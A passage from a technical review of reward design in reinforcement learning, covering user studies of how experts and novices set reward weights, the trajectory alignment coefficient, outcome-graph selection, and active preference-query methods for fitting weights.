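The researchers behind the audited driving rewards worked by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent on it, watched what the agent did and changed the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 of them (92%) had refined their latest one the same way. Respondents could name several starting points, and 15 had started from someone else's reward but only ten from a performance objective for the task. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent, and only two scored example trajectories, the check that exposed the faults in the driving rewards.

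Language models now run the same loop, writing a reward as program code, getting feedback on the agent trained on it, and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind on simulated robots. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, which probably explains why extra rounds bring less and less improvement.

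### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for an agent in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, but thirst returns with a probability of 10% on each later step. A run lasts 200 steps, and the agent should spend as many of them as possible not hungry.

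The participants came from four US research universities. Most were PhD students, and all had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course on it. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. This is a weighted sum of four features, each equal to 1 in one combination and 0 in the others, so participants wrote the reward by setting the four weights. A simple correct reward is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants shaped their rewards anyway.

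Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the true objective. Five of the 30 rewards failed this test when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 16 (53%) failed when they were in opposite corners, although each reward was supposed to work in every layout.

### Ranking conditions instead of adding up rewards

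Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% described ranking the four conditions from best to worst and choosing numbers to match. Only 30%, including some of those who described ranking, mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Booth and colleagues think participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they neglected this accumulation.

A participant labelled P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (reward 1), followed by being only hungry (0.3), being only thirsty (−0.35) and being both (−1). Although this ranking sounds sensible, the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

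A short calculation shows why. Suppose that food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty and then eats for ten steps, the average once it is there, with thirst returning on the last of them. It walks back for nine steps and drinks, which makes 29 steps in all. Assume that an agent drinking at every step never gets thirsty, and ignore discounting. The middle columns count the steps that the agent spends in each condition:

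| Behaviour over 29 steps | Both | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | P25's reward (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1) | P23's reward (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch food | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2.65 | 14.05 |
| Keep drinking | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8.7 | 14.5 |

Drinking scores higher than the trip to the food under both rewards, even though the trip keeps the agent fed for ten steps and drinking never feeds it. Most trips are worse than this one, because the agent gets thirsty before reaching the food 61% of the time. A ranking of the conditions leaves out how often each one occurs, which is the μ in w·μ.

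Changing P25's 0.3 to zero wouldn't be enough. The trip would then score −0.35 and drinking would score 0, because the penalties on the walk back cancel the reward for eating. Another participant, P5, noticed this while working and concluded that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large.

P23's reward fails only when the corners are far apart. When they are three steps apart, a similar trip takes 17 steps and scores 11.35, compared with 8.5 for drinking, so a designer who tested only that layout would see nothing wrong. P23 was one of the few participants who mentioned accumulation, and warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, but P23's own reward includes one.

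### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their rewards to a learning algorithm or its settings. All 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. The researchers retrained three standard algorithms on every reward these people had tried. A person counted as overfitting if any rejected reward clearly beat the final one under any of the three algorithms.

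This test is easy to fail. "Clearly" meant a lead of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training runs, an average of four steps per 200-step run. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical person's final choice had to pass about nine comparisons. The test also left out the settings that the person had used, so it can't show that the final reward suited those settings better. Some of the gaps were still large. Under one algorithm, the reward that participant P20 rejected kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per run, and the one P20 submitted kept it fed for 0.2.

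Their simulations give stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same world, ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some reordering is expected when the discount changes, because that changes the objective. But the learning rate affects only how the agent learns, and changing it gave a correlation of 0.11. Weights tuned by trial and error may therefore reflect the algorithm as much as what the designer wanted.

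### A score for agreement

Trial and error is slow because each new reward needs a newly trained agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose checking a reward against a person's ranking of some trajectories instead. Their score, the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC), applies a standard measure of agreement between rankings called Kendall's tau-b:

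TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

Suppose that the rocket's passengers hold Armstrong's weights, and a designer proposes a reward in which an uncomfortable acceleration counts as half a turn. The passengers compare five pairs of flights, written here as (turns, uncomfortable accelerations):

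| Preferred flight | Other flight | Scores under the proposed reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | (9, 8) | −12 and −13 | Agree |
| (10, 3) | (9, 8) | −11.5 and −13 | Agree |
| (9, 5) | (9, 8) | −11.5 and −13 | Agree |
| (12, 0) | (10, 3) | −12 and −11.5 | Disagree |
| (10, 3) | (9, 5) | −11.5 and −11.5 | Tie under the reward |

So P = 3, Q = 1, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, and TAC = 2/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.45. If the designer raises the penalty to 0.7 of a turn, all five pairs agree and TAC is 1. TAC would also be 1 if the penalty were ten turns, the passengers' own value. A TAC of 1 therefore means only that the weights are in the feasible weight region for those pairs.

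TAC also gives every disagreement equal weight. Muslimani and colleagues calculate it for Knox's example of a reward that favours sending out a car that crashes one time in ten. They compare this car with a certain success, a parked car and a certain crash. The reward ranks five of the six pairs as a sensible person would, for a TAC of 0.67, but it gets the most important pair wrong by ranking the risky car above the parked one.

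In processes that never end, multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change TAC. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The choice of trajectories affects it more. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and the correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories.

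### Choosing between two rewards

To test whether TAC helps people, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The participants first saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, that supposedly came from a domain expert. Everyone made choices under three conditions:

| Information shown | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
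|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, TAC and a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants took about half as long with TAC, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and doesn't include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. In the study, the ranking came from the true objective instead of an expert. The researchers also used that objective to decide which reward was better, so TAC came close to giving participants the right answer. A real expert's ranking would be noisier.

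Without TAC, six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet in 11 of the 12 pairs, the agent trained on the worse reward was fed for fewer than two steps per run, against 30 to 52 for the agent trained on the better one. In each of those 11 pairs, the worse reward gives a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one gives zero or a negative number. A participant who knew to check that sign would have got all 11 right. A reward of four numbers is about as easy to read as a reward can be, so this is evidence against the idea that people will spot a bad trade-off just because they can see the weights.

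### Tuning eight weights

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave people the harder job of setting the weights themselves. All 11 participants used reinforcement learning in their work and had a master's degree or a PhD. They worked on Lunar Lander, a simulation where the goal is to land a spacecraft between two flags. The reward has eight features: changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, use of the side and main engines, crashing, and landing safely. The researchers supplied all eight and assumed they were enough to express the objective, so participants didn't have to decide what to measure.

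One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. Participants watched 15 of the pairs and adjusted the weights to match the expert's preferences. After each change they saw the return of every clip, and six of the 11 participants also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

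| Group | Success rate for each person's reward | Mean | Average number of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TAC | 0, 0.17, 0.60, 0.99, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 44 |
| Without TAC | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 | 0.20 | 50 |

People with TAC also reported about 30% less mental workload. The difference in success is large, but it is based on 11 people, and the average for the group without TAC comes entirely from one participant. The reported p-value of 0.042 is from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

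TAC predicted success only loosely. A reward with a TAC of 0.62 produced agents that always landed on the pad, while one with 0.68 produced agents that never did. Another participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward had a TAC of 0.73 but a success rate of only 17%, perhaps because untrained agents rarely land safely and so get little reward to learn from.

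Some participants failed because their weights rewarded the wrong outcome. One added 20 points for a crash, and two others rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. All three had a success rate of zero. The mistake about distance is understandable, because the feature is named "progress toward the landing pad" but measures the change in distance, which is negative when the lander gets closer. A designer who wants progress has to give the feature a negative weight.

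Other mistakes are harder to see. Here are the final weights of two participants who both gave 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, −1 for distance and 1 for leg contact:

| Feature | Always landed on the pad | Never landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 | 0 |
| Tilt | −0.1 | −1 |
| Side engine | 0 | −0.1 |
| Main engine | 0 | −0.1 |

A likely explanation is that the engine penalty applies at every step. Firing one engine for 200 steps subtracts 20 points, twice the reward for landing. If so, this is the same accumulation mistake as in Hungry-Thirsty, even though each weight looks reasonable on its own.

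Getting the exact trade-offs right mattered less. Of the four rewards that produced a landing nearly every time, one weighted a crash ten times as heavily as a unit of distance, and two weighted it half as heavily. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found similar leeway in simulations of arm movements. Without a penalty for effort, varying the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, but too large a penalty for effort made the simulated person fail the task. Designers therefore need to know which weights they can set carelessly.

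### Fitting the weights to the score

Even with TAC, participants needed 44 adjustments on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also let an algorithm choose the weights. TAC is difficult to optimise directly because it jumps whenever a pair changes order and stays flat in between. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, is the average over all comparisons of

y × tanh(α w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if the person preferred the second. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. As α grows, each pair's contribution approaches 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, so the average approaches TAC if there are no ties.

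The usual method fits the Bradley-Terry model by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. If the current weights put one trajectory five points ahead but the person preferred the other, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy and, with α = 1, only 0.0002 under Soft-TAC. The small gradient keeps one mistaken answer from changing the weights much, but it also means that Soft-TAC barely corrects the weights when they are wrong and the person was right.

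Muslimani and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, wrong answers don't change which weights are best, provided that each answer is more likely right than wrong and some reward fits all the correct answers. In Lunar Lander, weights learned with Soft-TAC had an average success rate of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for those learned with cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant. The simulation's hand-written reward had a success rate of 1.

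The clearest gain came in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, where the algorithm learned a single weight, on progress along the track, from 1,429 comparisons of lap times while the other weights stayed fixed. Soft-TAC set the weight to 7.0 and produced agents that averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, while cross-entropy set it to 0.5 and produced agents that averaged 277.7 seconds. For races against other cars, the researchers used comparisons of driving style to learn weights for overtaking and collisions, which produced clearly different aggressive and timid drivers. People had again chosen which features to use and which weights to fix.

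### People without training

All these participants knew reinforcement learning. For *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited people online, and most of them had never taken an AI course. The paper compares rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the agent finishes, such as "the suitcase is at its destination".

Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. The reward was a table of scores for fact-action pairs. When the agent acted, it received the sum of that action's scores for all the facts that were true at the time. This is a weighted sum with roughly 24 to 35 features, and most of the weights can be left at zero.

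| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlight facts becoming false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, people often included facts in their goals that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which made the goals impossible to achieve. When the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, the advantage of rewards disappeared. Rani and colleagues conclude that people are about as good at specifying rewards as goals. Each follow-up had only 15 goals and 15 rewards, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

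They also argue, based on the last version, that rewards are harder to write without actions. That doesn't follow from their data, because that version had higher accuracy than the main study and used only one of the three tasks.

Participants preferred goals. In the main study, writing a reward took 1.8 times as long as writing a goal, and the average workload was 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. Thirteen of the 15 participants found goals easier. Another 15 people saw a finished goal or reward and picked the matching video from three options. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, but most found goals easier to interpret.

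These results are more encouraging than the experts' results, but the tasks were easier. Nothing happened at random, the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop, and a reward counted as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in one video. Booth's experts had to write a reward that worked in every layout, and many of their rewards failed because the agent could collect points forever at the water.

A reward can also feel easy to set without being correct. *MyoInteract* (2026) describes a workshop in which 12 people, eight of them new to reinforcement learning, used sliders to set up tasks for a simulated human body. They generally found the interface intuitive, and most of their suggestions were about changing the reward weights, for example to make the movements less jittery. The workshop did not measure whether the rewards expressed what the participants wanted.

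### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests whether splitting a reward into outcomes and weights makes it easier to write. Everyone in Booth's study chose values for the same four numbers, and everyone in the Lunar Lander study chose values for the same eight weights. Rani and colleagues compared a weighted sum with a goal, not with another form of reward. The studies show that people often set weights badly, but people might do even worse with a reward that isn't split up this way.

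No published study appears to have made this comparison. One of the closest, *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), compares a single reward with a pair of rewards, one for choosing subtasks and one for how the agent carries them out. But language models wrote the rewards, people only rated the resulting behaviour, and the rewards were split by level of the task rather than by outcome. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests whether people teach a robot better when an explanation first names the feature that the robot's reward leaves unclear, so it compares ways to ask about weights.

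Hungry-Thirsty would suit the missing experiment because Booth's four numbers form a small reward table, with one entry for every condition that can affect the reward. Researchers could ask one group to fill in this table and another to choose two weights, one for each step when the agent isn't hungry and one for each step when it isn't thirsty. On the lucky trip described earlier, the agent is fed for ten steps and free of thirst for 19. If it only drinks instead, it is free of thirst for all 29. The trip therefore scores higher whenever being fed has the larger weight. People choosing weights would only have to rank the two outcomes correctly to get this case right, but a correct ranking isn't enough with the table. Unlucky trips would require a wider gap between the weights. P25, who thought that avoiding thirst was more important than avoiding hunger, would probably have got it wrong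 with either method.

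## Methods for choosing outcomes and fitting weights, and their tests

The people in those studies entered the weights themselves. In other methods, a person only describes the task and compares outcomes, and a program works out the weights. Shi and Knox propose the most complete framework of this kind. It turns a task description into a linear reward by listing outcomes, choosing a subset that takes few resources to use, and fitting the weights. They report no experiment, so their claims depend on their argument and on tests of similar methods.

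### From a task to a list of outcomes

The designer lists everything that seems to matter, then keeps asking why each item matters until the answers lead to nothing more basic. On a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both save time, so "minimize time" replaces them. Avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes become "minimize cost", driving safely becomes "minimize collisions", and driving smoothly becomes "minimize passenger discomfort".

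Each objective then needs a measurement. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars, peak acceleration or jerk for collisions, and a satisfaction score for passenger discomfort. They define these features for whole trajectories and give no rule for dividing them into steps. Peak acceleration works as a step-by-step reward only with the running maximum described earlier. The satisfaction score is hard to use in a simulator, which has no passengers to survey.

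In such cases, they suggest replacing an outcome that nobody can observe during training with one of its causes. If an agent could game a measurement, they recommend adding several different measurements, so that gaming all of them at once would require behaviour close to what the designer wants. The next step can undo this second remedy, because it is meant to remove overlapping measurements.

### Choosing a cheap subset

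Shi and Knox draw the outcomes as a graph without loops, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Every outcome has a cost, such as the difficulty of measuring it, and the designer marks the ones that the reward must account for. An outcome counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The aim is to select outcomes that cover every marked one at the lowest total cost.

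Suppose a designer of a self-driving car marks injuries and repair bills in this graph:

| Outcome | Causes in the graph | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | None | 1 |
| Following distance | None | 2 |
| Collisions | Speed, following distance | 4 |
| Injuries | Collisions | 6 |
| Repair bills | Collisions | 3 |

Measuring injuries and repair bills directly costs 9. Measuring collisions covers both for 4, and measuring speed and following distance covers everything for 3.

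Shi and Knox prove that a selection is valid exactly when it blocks every path of arrows from an outcome with no listed cause to a marked outcome. If a path avoided the selection, its first outcome would be uncovered, so the next would be too, and so on to the marked outcome. Finding the lowest-cost selection is therefore a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. If each outcome is treated as a pipe whose capacity is its cost, the largest flow equals the cost of the lowest-cost cut. In this example, speed lets through 1 unit and following distance lets through 2, so the lowest cost is 3.

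This would work well if detecting a collision cost only 2, because the algorithm would select collisions alone and the reward would not penalise the same crash again through the repair bill. With the costs in the table, though, the reward contains speed and following distance but no collisions. Speed and following distance are ways of driving safely, so the procedure has replaced an outcome with reward shaping. Shi and Knox say that their framework reduces reward hacking because it avoids rewarding "shaped intermediate behaviors", but in a simplified version of this step, designers add shaping terms from higher in the graph if the agent learns too slowly. The main version could include the same variables as substitutes for outcomes.

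Coverage is also not enough to make a linear reward accurate. Speed and following distance might fully determine the risk of a crash, but a high speed is much more dangerous with a short gap than with a long one. A weighted sum of the two variables gives each a fixed weight, so it can't express that interaction.

The rule for removing loops causes another problem. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions affect each other, but they keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions because trip time can be measured first. In a graph with only these two outcomes, selecting trip time would also cover collisions, so the method would choose a reward that ignores collisions. A realistic graph would include other causes of collisions, which the selection would also have to cover, but the example shows that a wrong arrow or a missing cause can lead the method to leave out an important outcome.

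### Halving the range of weights

Shi and Knox find the weights by asking a person to compare invented outcome totals. Under a linear reward, only the difference between two totals affects which is better. A program can therefore construct a comparison for any cut through the feasible weight region, without searching for two real trajectories whose totals differ by the required amounts.

With two outcomes, the best strategy is to keep halving the range. Suppose the rocket's passengers hold Armstrong's weights, so an uncomfortable acceleration is as bad as ten turns, and the designer knows only that both outcomes are bad. The ratio of the weights then corresponds to an angle between 0 degrees, where only turns matter, and 90 degrees, where only discomfort matters. The tangent of the angle is the price of an uncomfortable acceleration in turns. Each question asks whether the true price is higher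 than the one at the middle of the remaining range:

| Question | Is an uncomfortable acceleration worse than this many turns? | Answer | Remaining prices, in turns | Remaining angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Yes | Above 1.00 | 45° |
| 2 | 2.41 | Yes | Above 2.41 | 22.5° |
| 3 | 5.03 | Yes | Above 5.03 | 11.3° |
| 4 | 10.15 | No | 5.03 to 10.15 | 5.6° |
| 5 | 6.74 | Yes | 6.74 to 10.15 | 2.8° |
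| 6 | 8.11 | Yes | 8.11 to 10.15 | 1.4° |
| 7 | 9.02 | Yes | 9.02 to 10.15 | 0.7° |

Seven answers shrink the range from 90 degrees to 90/2⁷, or about 0.7 degrees. The first answer is enough to decide how the rocket should fly, since the gentle flight is best whenever avoiding an uncomfortable acceleration is worth more than 2/3 of a turn. The later answers matter if the designer wants to reuse the weights elsewhere. Three answers are enough to decide whether to use the booster that saves five turns and causes one uncomfortable acceleration.

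However, equal steps in angle are not equal steps in the ratio between two weights. If the questions were about lethal accelerations, each of which counts as much as 1,000 turns, seven answers would establish only that the ratio is above 81. It would take eleven answers to place it between 652 and 1,304. Counting turns in hundreds would fix this, but the designer would need a rough idea of the ratio to choose that unit.

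#### More than two outcomes

According to Shi and Knox, n outcomes require roughly n log κ questions, where κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial range and ε is the tolerance. With eight outcomes, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 800 and n log₂ κ is about 77, although the formula omits a constant factor. Each question should cut through the centre of the remaining region, which can be defined in several ways. The analytic centre is the point with the largest product of distances to the boundaries, while the volumetric centre depends on a measure of volume.

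Shi and Knox list n log κ questions for both the analytic and the volumetric centre, and consider the analytic centre sufficient in most cases. But the paper they cite, *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization* (Jiang, Lee and colleagues, 2020), lists n log κ only for the volumetric centre and n log² κ for the analytic centre. In the example with eight outcomes, the extra factor of log κ makes the bound nearly ten times larger.

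The guarantee also doesn't ensure that every weight is known precisely. The methods that Jiang and colleagues describe either find a point in an unknown region or prove that the region contains no ball of radius ε, but a region too thin to hold such a ball can still be long. The designer might know the weight of discomfort to three digits and still know almost nothing about the weight of a lethal acceleration. With more than two outcomes, infinitely many cuts pass through any centre, and Shi and Knox don't specify which one to use.

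Another method does guarantee that the weights end up close to the true ones. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) reduces the problem to a series of two-outcome problems. For the rocket, a program would first find the ratio between turns and uncomfortable accelerations by halving. It would then treat these two as a single outcome, combined in that ratio, and compare it with lethal accelerations. With d outcomes, there are d − 1 rounds. By the paper's formulas, 84 correct answers are enough to place eight weights within 0.05 of the true direction, measured as the distance between vectors of length 1. So the number Shi and Knox promise is about right, though their argument doesn't fully establish it.

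### Wrong answers and hard questions

Those figures assume that people never make mistakes. Shi and Knox point out that their method never produces conflicting constraints, because each question divides the remaining region and either answer leaves part of it. For the same reason, the method can't detect a wrong answer. If the passenger wrongly answers "no" to the second question in the table and answers the rest correctly, the estimate ends up between 2.33 and 2.41 turns instead of about ten. The final range is still 0.7 degrees wide, and no later question reveals the mistake. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the seven is wrong.

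A wrong answer to a close question causes a smaller error in the final price. For example, when the true price is ten turns, the fourth question asks about a price of 10.15, and a wrong answer to it leads to a final price between 10.2 and 11.6.

Chen and colleagues allow for wrong answers by keeping a probability for every direction. If people answer wrongly with probability ρ, then after each answer they multiply the probability of the directions it supports by 2(1 − ρ) and that of the others by 2ρ. With ρ = 0.1, these factors are 1.8 and 0.2, so later answers can raise the probability of a direction that a wrong answer made unlikely. Their analysis assumes the same error rate for every question, but people probably make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal, and repeated halving produces many such questions.

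Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed a similar approach in robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), their program constructs pairs of driving trajectories for people to compare, choosing each pair so that the answer is expected to rule out the largest volume of possible weights. In driving simulations, this found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories for them. They also tested it with real users. Finding the best next question takes time, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) proposes generating several at once.

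Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that choosing questions to rule out the most volume can produce useless ones. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which few people could tell apart. They also proved that showing the same trajectory twice maximises the volume-removal formula. The choice is then 50:50 under any weights, so every weight vector loses half its probability. This scores as a large removal, although the answer gives no information about which weights are right.

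Their alternative is to maximise the information gained:

information = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty if the weights were known)

For two identical trajectories, both terms equal one bit, so the question gives no information. A question gives nearly one bit if half the plausible weights clearly favour one option and half the other. In simulations and in a study with a Fetch robot, users found these questions easier, and the robot learned faster. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop asking, which applies once the expected value of another answer falls below the cost of asking.

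Shi and Knox's method can't use questions that compare identical totals, because two identical totals define no cut. It can also multiply both totals in a close question by the same number. For example, the seventh question in the table could compare ten uncomfortable accelerations with 90 turns instead of one acceleration with nine turns. Under the Bradley-Terry model with Armstrong's weights, this raises the chance of a correct answer from 73% to over 99.9%. But people who judge by proportion would find the larger question just as hard, and Shi and Knox haven't tested this change.

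### Imagined outcomes and language-model judges

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents experimental results for a related method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). EARS produces a reward without running an agent in the environment, which is useful when real trials are dangerous or simulations are slow.

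In the first stage, two language models discuss the task, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list possible objectives, discard those that the available observations can't measure, and write the rest as short Python functions. For pandemic policy, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the restrictions. The models also estimate a range for each feature's total. A feature between a and b at each step normally gets a range from Ha to Hb over H steps, but a feature that isn't summed over steps, such as whether a failure occurred, stays at 0 or 1.

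Even with this exception, the final reward applies the weights at every step. If the failure feature stays at 1 for 50 steps, the agent receives the penalty 50 times, although the comparisons treated the failure as a single event. The designer therefore has to make sure that the feature registers only once or that a failure ends the run.

In the second stage, the program generates outcome totals by drawing each feature at random from its range. It considers only pairs of totals that differ in at most two features, on the untested assumption that such pairs are easier to judge. It then picks the most informative pair, gets a preference and repeats.

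Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit the weights in one of two ways. If the judge may make mistakes, they use the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model and pick pairs on which ten reward networks disagree. If the judge is reliable, they use linear programming to find weights that satisfy

w·(Φ_preferred − Φ_other) ≥ ε

for every comparison, where ε is a small positive number. For each possible new pair, they calculate the lowest and highest score difference among the weights that still fit. If one is negative and the other positive, the pair is worth asking about.

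For example, the rocket passenger's earlier answers imply that an uncomfortable acceleration is as bad as 3/8 to 2/3 of a turn. With the weight on turns fixed at −1, the ten-turn flight with three uncomfortable accelerations scores between 0.25 points less and 0.33 points more than the nine-turn flight with five. Either flight could score higher, so the program would consider this pair. The gentle flight never scores below the hard one in this range, so comparing them again would add no information. A pair's priority is the gap between the highest and lowest possible differences in score. This gap grows as the options differ more, so the program tends to favour comparisons between very different outcomes.

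#### Three tasks and their results

The tests used pandemic, blood-glucose and traffic simulations from Pan and colleagues, with two true rewards for each. In one set of experiments, a language model read a written description of the objectives before making the comparisons. The alternative method gave a language model the same description and asked it to write the reward directly. A "realistic" description was meant to resemble what a careful person might write, while a "detailed" one was written by a model that had seen the true reward's code.

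The table gives the average TAC over three runs for four of the six rewards, where 1 is a perfect score:

| True reward | Realistic: direct prompting | Realistic: EARS | Detailed: direct prompting | Detailed: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, mainly health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, mainly treatment cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic, without a political penalty | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
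| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS helped most where direct prompting did badly. When the true reward was average speed, a model could write it down without help. When EARS used the realistic description, it did worse than direct prompting on the other traffic reward, which combined speed, safe distances and smooth driving. With the detailed description, both methods did poorly on that reward, at 0.17 for direct prompting and 0.20 for EARS.

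In other experiments, a simulated judge based on the true reward answered 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons. EARS generally needed no more comparisons than two methods that learned from real trajectories, but those methods used the simulator's raw observations, while EARS used designed features. The features seem to have mattered a great deal. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had EARS generate values for the raw observations, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one glucose reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a short, relevant list of outcomes helps than that imagined trajectories are as good as real ones.

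The simulated judge's labels also contained information about the test. The true reward scores real steps, not imagined totals, so the researchers fitted a second function to convert one into the other. They fitted it to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they later used to calculate TAC, which makes the simulated judge's results a poor guide to new trajectories. The language model's comparisons didn't use this function, so the results in the table are better evidence.

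Neither set of experiments used human comparisons, and other models wrote the descriptions that the language-model judge read. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train agents on the learned rewards, because training in these environments takes a lot of computation. TAC predicted success only loosely in the Lunar Lander study, so a score of 0.85 doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### Asking people about the outcomes that remain unclear

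Most tests with people use robots that are given a list of features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a method in which people say which feature matters as well as which trajectory is better. In a laboratory study of driving style, participants preferred the car trained this way to one trained only on comparisons, and they reported a better experience teaching it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* instead has the robot work out which features a person's demonstrations left unclear, then concentrate its questions on those. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee across a table, for example, may pay little attention to how close the cup gets to a person nearby. The robot sorts the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they left unclear and those that are irrelevant. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about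 the unclear ones, and assumes that the weights on the irrelevant ones are close to zero.

In simulations of two tasks, this improved the reward the robot achieved by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of a task with two unclear features.

Twelve people then taught the coffee task under four conditions, with or without the targeted questions and with or without an explanation that named the unclear feature. The targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and they worked better together than separately. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But the researchers assigned the reward that participants taught. They told participants the four objectives, showed them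 good trajectories, and gave the robot the correct list of unclear features. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a known objective more efficiently this way, but it did not test whether they can discover their own weights.

The explanation also had a drawback. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. The same problem appeared in a simulation with one unclear feature, where explanations helped at first, but the reward later declined as the robot kept asking about that feature alone. If a judge considers only one outcome, a reliable answer shows whether more of it is good or bad. Measuring how much of another outcome it is worth requires a comparison in which the judge weighs both.

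### When an outcome's importance depends on context

Even a well-measured exchange rate between outcomes may apply only in some situations. Keeping a robot arm away from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. A fixed weight on distance would either keep the arm too far from a cold stove or let it get too close to a hot one.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weights fixed and let the features change:

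r(s) = w₁φ′₁(s) + w₂φ′₂(s) + … + wₖφ′ₖ(s)

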